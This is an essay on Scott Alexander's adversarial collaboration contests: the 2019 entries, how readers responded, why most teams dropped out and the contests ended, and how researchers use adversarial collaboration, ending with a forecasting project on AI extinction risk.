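Many readers suspected that the meat eater had not argued very hard. One suggested pairing a hardcore vegan with HarmlessFrog, a commenter who ate no plants for health reasons. Another, Said Achmiz, thought one author was a committed vegetarian and the other just ate meat and had no strong opinions about it. Mark Webb, who had co-written the vaccination essay the year before, called the result one-sided. He said he would rather the pair had failed to finish, because then he would at least have known how little the sides had in common.

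David G replied as "ACC2019 Omnivore" in the comments on the meat essay, writing that he was allowed to change his mind and explaining where he had. He had planned to argue that eating meat was crucial to the evolution of large human brains, but found that what mattered was getting enough calories without spending all day chewing raw food. He had thought chickens only about 40% likely to be conscious until he read more about their brains and behaviour. He had expected the health and environmental case for vegetarianism to be weak, but came to find it persuasive overall, though he still had little confidence in the details. He did not change his mind about habituation, and still thought that factory-farmed pigs had lives slightly better than nothing. Froolow still thought their lives were much worse than nothing, and the model used David G's view.

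Froolow added that "raving" best described his starting position and that he had probably moved further than his partner. He now believed that fish probably aren't conscious and that it is better to eat cows than chickens. Yet on the scale they had published, he moved two points and David G moved five, so the scores are only a rough guide to how far each of them moved.

Achmiz objected that someone who starts from an extreme position can compromise a great deal and still end up well on their own side. He also thought the essay had ignored people like him, who don't believe that animals matter morally at all. David G accepted this and said he was not the right person to represent that view.

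His answer deals well with the charge of laziness, because he could name the arguments he had brought, the ones he had lost and the one he had won. But Achmiz was right that he had never been firmly opposed to vegetarianism. A highly uncertain 2 is not far from neutral, and at the outset he was already open to the idea that farming was a moral disaster. (He could also imagine the opposite: that he ought to buy meat and throw it away, so that more animals would get to live.)

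Alexander was satisfied with David G's explanation, but he said on Slate Star Codex that readers had raised the same suspicion about other essays. Sometimes an author had argued their own position well, but others on the same side held it for different reasons. With unlimited money, he would have hired well-known intellectuals whom everyone trusted not to give in too easily. He joked that he was delighted to have found the one part of the world where people change their minds too readily. The commenter Aapje replied that someone who changes their mind that much probably held the position weakly or hadn't researched it well.

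Agreement between firmer opponents would have been more impressive, but they might not have reached any. A reader called onyomi made this point about pairing HarmlessFrog with a militant vegan, saying the two might start so far apart that they could only list each side's arguments.

### The other six essays

Joel P and Missingno wrote about infant circumcision. They found that its measurable health benefits were small and its measurable harms were hard to distinguish from zero. Alexander loved the essay but regretted retitling it to include the ethics of the practice, when the authors had set out only to compare benefits and harms.

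BlockOfNihilism and Icerun asked when during fetal development abortion becomes morally wrong. Alexander thought they had made no particular mistakes with an almost entirely moral question, but that the essay didn't quite come together. One voter believed Icerun's position had shifted somewhat because Icerun had to assemble arguments for it.

Nick D and Rob S considered whether people should colonise space to reduce the risk of human extinction. Alexander complained that they gave a lot of evidence for one side, then switched to the other in a single paragraph because a project might lose its funding. If their conclusion depended on that risk, he wanted them to examine it properly, for instance by asking whether a government could permanently transfer the money to an independent foundation.

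Nita J and Patrick N explained how gene editing works and how far it had advanced, with many citations and a few noticeable errors. They hardly addressed the question in their title, whether people should use it on humans. Even so, one voter who had known the gene-editing tool CRISPR mostly from press releases came away less enthusiastic about it.

Doug S and Erusian, whose 2018 partner had dropped out, wrote about whether automation will cause an economic crisis. Alexander thought they were broadly right but did not find the essay exciting, because he had written about much of the same material himself. He was surprised that it didn't get more votes.

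Seth S and Jeremiah G asked how much significance people should give to spiritual experiences. Alexander particularly liked their section on near-death experiences and expected to keep thinking about it. But he felt that they had not tried very hard to reach a conclusion and had not given him a way to test what might cause such experiences.

### Factual and moral questions

Alexander used the circumcision essay as his main example of why pairs should stick to factual questions where the disagreement is about what the research shows. Its authors had assessed the medical evidence well, but most people who argue about circumcision turned out to disagree about something else. A parent who thinks it wrong to remove part of a child's body without consent will not change their mind because the complication rate is low.

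Before the essays appeared, a reader called Jliw predicted on Slate Star Codex that the essays on calorie restriction and space would be better than those on circumcision and meat, because people find it easier to be fair about subjects that don't upset them. One of the two essays Jliw favored won, but the meat essay nearly beat it, and Alexander reported that the circumcision essay did better than average with voters.

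The automation essay also fits Alexander's rule poorly. Whether automation will cause an economic crisis is a factual question, though one about the future, and he thought the essay answered it well, yet few readers voted for it. The gene editing essay was full of facts, but they did not settle the question it asked. The rule is still sensible, but it fits Alexander's own judgment of the essays better than it fits the readers' preferences.

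He acknowledged that the meat essay was an exception. It tried to cover every plausible argument for and against vegetarianism, and he thought it succeeded through an extraordinary amount of work. Its spreadsheet probably helped too, because someone who thought chickens were not conscious could change that number and see that the case for vegetarianism became much weaker but did not quite disappear. The circumcision essay had no equivalent for readers with different values. The meat essay's spreadsheet, though, was useful only to people willing to add up harms and benefits. J.D. Sockinger, a vegan of about 15 years, believed it was wrong to use animals at all, however well farmers treated them, and the spreadsheet had no number that represented this belief.

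### How readers responded

Blog comments were overwhelmingly negative, even about the two winners, which baffled Alexander. But comments on the voting survey were mostly positive, and every essay received at least 25 votes. Alexander published a selection of the kinder remarks to make up for the criticism, and said that nitpicking is easier than praising. Aapje, a commenter who had hoped that two people could at least match Alexander's evidence reviews, suggested that readers had expected too much. Another commenter, Orion, pointed out that if Alexander has to read 20 studies for a review, each collaborator has to read 20 as well, and getting two people to do that is harder than getting one.

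The circumcision essay caused the most anger. One reader threatened to boycott the blog because Alexander had published it. Brian Earp, an ethicist at Yale and a critic of infant circumcision, wrote a long response, which Alexander linked to in a later open thread. According to readers who discussed it on Slate Star Codex, Earp questioned whether circumcising infants has any practical advantage over waiting until they are older. Some readers wanted Alexander to add the response to the essay, and one said that otherwise they would trust everything on the blog 10–20% less. A reader called GearRatio accused Earp of misusing a study and of judging benefits and harms by different standards. Another, NoRandomWalk, had found Earp persuasive but became unsure again after reading GearRatio's objections.

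The meat essay had the most visible effect on readers' reported behavior. Alexander quoted ten readers who had changed their diet or planned to. Several were eating less chicken and more fish, as the model would suggest. One had cut their meat consumption by about 80%, and another said their whole family would eat less. One had given up pork, although in the model the pigs themselves were slightly better off for being farmed. The readers volunteered these accounts within weeks of reading the essay, and nobody measured what they ate or checked whether the changes lasted.

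Some readers moved the other way. One, who was largely vegetarian, commented on David G and Froolow's essay that it would probably lead them to eat some meat, as long as it didn't come from a factory farm. Another vegetarian was considering eating fish.

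## Why the contests ended and what followed

Alexander stopped after two contests. When he announced the 2019 winners on Slate Star Codex, he wrote that 22 of the 30 teams had dropped out before the deadline. In July 2018, he had reported that only two of the first contest's 15 teams had submitted an essay on time and that a third wanted more time. He had four essays after the extension, but some may have come from new pairs, who were allowed to enter late, so at least 11 of the original 15 teams failed.

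About 27% of teams finished in 2019, and at most 27% did in 2018. Twice as many teams signed up for the second contest, when Alexander offered more money and better-organized matchmaking, but they were no more likely to finish.

### Why so few teams finished

The need for two people may explain much of this. If each writer has an even chance of finishing a project, and the chances are independent, half of lone writers would finish but only a quarter of pairs would, which is close to the share of pairs that did.

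Many participants lost their partners. In the accounts that Alexander published on Slate Star Codex after the first contest, a_reader felt lucky to have had flame7926 as a partner after seeing how many others had been left on their own. Flame7926 wondered why so many had dropped out, and thought that seeing a partner make progress helps people keep working. A reader called aristides, who had signed up in 2018, blamed "coordination difficulties" for dropping out.

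Entrants also had little time. In 2019 they had a little over three months, enough for about seven exchanges of drafts at Mark Webb's pace of two weeks per exchange. Webb advised future pairs to allow extra time and perhaps save their essay for a later round.

Two readers, robirahman and niko, were writing about the healthiest diet, with robirahman in favour of protein and niko against meat. In December 2019, robirahman wrote on Slate Star Codex that the subject was too broad to cover exhaustively in three months, and asked if they could enter their piece the following year. Alexander said that would be fine, but he wasn't sure there would be another contest.

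Some pairs had trouble settling on a question. Edrith and Atreic registered to write about changes to the British benefits system, which Edrith thought had been fair and effective. Atreic wrote on Slate Star Codex that much of the work might go into agreeing on a title. Atreic wanted to ask whether the "undeserving poor" exist, and felt uncomfortable even typing the phrase. Their essay was not among the eight that Alexander published.

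Experience in the 2018 contest didn't guarantee success in 2019. By the end of July 2019, flame7926 had registered with a new partner to write about incarceration, and TracingWoodgrains had joined two teams, one on critical learning periods (ages at which children learn certain things best) and one on reducing the abortion rate. None of these three teams produced an entry. John Buridan also wanted to try again, with a "much tighter and shorter piece" on whether history is predictable. He found someone interested, but no essay on that subject appeared. All three contestants had shown the year before that they could work patiently with an opponent, so temperament can't fully explain why these projects weren't completed.

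Temperament is probably part of the explanation, which makes the finished essays a poor guide to how the format works in general. According to a_reader, an entrant needs conscientiousness, some agreeableness and a tendency to see opponents as mistaken rather than hostile. Buridan and Christian Flanery said they could trust each other because they already had an intellectual rapport. Pairs like these are more likely to finish, and to do so on good terms and with softened opinions. Alexander reported in 2018 that almost everyone had moderated their views a little, but he had heard only from people who had finished.

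The bias could sometimes run the other way. Two people who found in their first week that they agreed would have had little reason to write a long essay about it. And a team that collapsed because somebody got a new job isn't evidence of whether opponents can cooperate. Joel Salomon had suggested before the first contest that someone collect accounts from the failed teams, but nobody did, so we can't tell how many quit because they were busy and how many because they couldn't stand each other.

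The risk of losing a partner affected finished essays too. Webb had accepted weak language about vaccines because he thought Mark Davis would otherwise leave. Dropout may also help explain why readers in 2019 suspected some authors of giving in too easily, since more stubborn participants may have been in teams that fell apart.

### Why Alexander stopped

After the first contest, Alexander planned to devote at least as much time and money to the format the following year. By December 2019 he was undecided about a third round. In a comment on Slate Star Codex, he said he had hoped adversarial collaborations would be "an amazing new truthseeking tool" that would catch on once he got things started. He still thought they were pretty good, but he didn't see anyone else eager to try one. He had to fight hard to get entries on time, or at all, and the contest usually ended in a mess of people disappearing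 or giving up.

When Scott Alexander announced the 2019 winners, he said he didn't expect to hold another contest the next year. He worried about how much work the 22 failed teams had wasted, and he had spent a surprising amount of time converting Word and Google Docs files into blog posts. He also felt that he had explored the format well enough in two years, and that it was now up to people with real questions to adapt it to their needs. He remained interested in adversarial collaborations and said there was a decent chance he would publish any that readers sent him.

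These are mostly complaints about how much work the contests took. Alexander had criticised several of the essays, but he didn't say he was stopping because they were bad or because too few authors had changed their minds.

Some readers thought Alexander was giving up too soon. One, called Hummingbird, argued that a new format might need more than two rounds to win wider appeal, and offered to take over the coordination. Alexander liked the idea of switching to book reviews because people in the community already wrote excellent ones without being asked. Another reader, whereamigoing, argued that this was a reason to hold contests for adversarial collaborations instead, since they needed encouragement and book reviews would happen anyway.

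That argument is good if the aim is to spread the format, but weaker if the aim is to publish good essays with limited effort, which Alexander seems to have cared about more by then.

Other readers thought Alexander had recruited the wrong people. Randy M pointed out that he was asking for research papers as spare-time passion projects, and that the practice would be more useful if it spread among professional researchers and reporters. RC-cola-and-a-moon-pie wanted experts with years of study, who would be better at choosing the most important data and arguments. Another reader replied that Alexander had neither the money nor the connections for that. Alexander wished he could pay famous intellectuals to take part.

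Aapje thought he might not need to. Some influential people read the blog, and one essay that resonated might persuade a newspaper to try the format. Since nobody could predict which essay that would be, Aapje compared the contests to firing a shotgun and recommended producing more essays. But at the 2019 rate, Alexander would have had to recruit nearly four teams for every essay he published.

### Book reviews

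A book review needs only one author, so an entry can't fail because a partner drops out. Aristides, who had dropped out in 2018, expected reviews to attract many more entries for the same prize money, and suggested keeping some of the adversarial spirit by requiring reviewers to choose books whose main argument they rejected. This would test whether reviewers could describe an opponent's view fairly, although the opponent would have no chance to correct them.

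Alexander called for book reviews in May 2020, but the contest was delayed until 2021, by which time he had moved to a new blog, Astral Codex Ten. The contest was still running in 2025, when he asked for reviews of anything except books. In *Open Thread 382*, he thanked the 152 people who had sent one in. *Non-Book Review Contest 2025 Winners* lists a retired engineer's review of the Watergate affair among the honourable mentions.

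The adversarial collaboration contests had produced 12 essays in two years. Comparing that with the number of reviews isn't quite fair, because the two blogs may have had different readerships and a review can take far less work than the 50 to 100 hours TracingWoodgrains recommended for a collaboration. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that Alexander was right about what he could get from his readers.

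### TracingWoodgrains in 2025

TracingWoodgrains (Jack Despain Zhou) later co-founded the Center for Educational Progress, a nonprofit that wants schools to pursue excellence. In a 2025 interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast, *How to unleash student potential in education*, he didn't mention the contest, but he retold the dispute over tracking from his essay with Michael Pershan. He now called it "unambiguous" that ability grouping works better for high achievers, and he most strongly recommended grouping students by ability rather than age.

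Zhou also cited Direct Instruction, which Pershan had used as a cautionary example, as evidence that this kind of teaching can help students at every level. He seems to have used what he learned from the collaboration to argue for something close to his original position.

Zhou doubted that shared facts would settle such arguments. He gave the example of two writers on education, Freddie deBoer and Bryan Caplan, who he thought would agree on almost all the facts. He expected them to disagree anyway, because deBoer wants a more egalitarian society and Caplan wants the government to spend far less on schools. Zhou had described his own disagreement with Pershan in similar terms seven years earlier.

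### How researchers do it

When Alexander complained that nobody was taking up adversarial collaboration, scientists were already using it, but rarely. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) listed 11 projects published between 1988 and 2019 in which rival researchers had produced new findings together, and six published since. They thought they had probably missed some.

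Researchers usually design a study together and preregister their predictions, recording them before they collect any data. The Association for Psychological Science invites such work in a *Call for Papers* for one of its journals, because supporters and critics of a hypothesis must first agree on what would be a fair test. It refers interested authors to the Adversarial Collaboration Project at the University of Pennsylvania for funding and advice. The project also gives an award to early-career researchers on opposing sides of a question. In January 2025 the award went to Shauna Bowes and Jonah Koetke, who planned to study intellectual humility and receptivity to conspiracy theories.

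Bowes had already worked on a larger dispute over which people are slowest to change their political beliefs when they see new evidence. Some psychologists think conservatives are slowest, others think people at both extremes are, and others expect no difference between left and right. Bowes and colleagues (2025) tested all three ideas in two preregistered American studies with 6,181 participants, reported in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, rigidity-of-extremes, or symmetry*. An earlier version was subtitled "The Answer Depends on the Question".

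Alexander's contestants could hardly have run a study that size. They could have written down what they expected the existing research to show, though such predictions are less of a test when each side has already read some of that research. Webb and Davis came closest to doing this, by agreeing at the start on what would make them concede.

Even with better tests, researchers rarely report being won over. Isch and colleagues asked 29 scholars from 13 projects, through surveys or interviews, whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% described some change, 24% described none, and 41% gave answers the team classed as complicated. One participant said people don't change their minds much and "just open them a little wider". Another objected that scientists' prior beliefs are irrelevant to science.

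None of the 29 said that the results had favoured their opponent's side more than their own, and five complained that their opponent hadn't moved far enough. One researcher who had served as an arbiter in several projects thought the small changes in opinion were reasonable, because the results tended to show that both sides had been exaggerating. The contestants were more generous. Webb gave up vaccine mandates, and David G listed the arguments about meat that he had lost. Conceding was probably easier for them because they were amateurs with no published theory to defend.

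The scholars were much more positive about the work itself. Most thought their joint project was better than their other research, and none thought it was worse. They found it harder than an ordinary collaboration, but when asked about personal conflict, they most often reported none. Twenty-seven of the 29 would do it again, although nine of them would be choosy about the partner or the question.

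This survey has the same weakness as the contest authors' accounts. Isch and colleagues wrote to 87 people, including the members of one project that had broken down into separate papers, but got no reply from anyone who had started a collaboration and failed to finish it. They also relied on participants' memories, and recommended that future studies ask participants for their beliefs before and after collaborating.

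Their participants gave advice that might have saved some of Alexander's teams. Several recommended a written agreement before starting, almost like a contract, and a neutral arbiter trusted by both sides. Arbiters said they had to chase busy people about deadlines as well as settle arguments. One sometimes had to put the opponents in separate email threads and negotiate with each side. In the contests, a writer whose partner stopped answering emails had nobody else to chase them.

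One project did record participants' beliefs before and after their discussions. In the spring of 2023, 11 people worried about artificial intelligence and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks discussing whether it would cause human extinction or an irreversible collapse of civilisation by 2100. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to growing political and public attention to the danger after the release of the AI model GPT-4.
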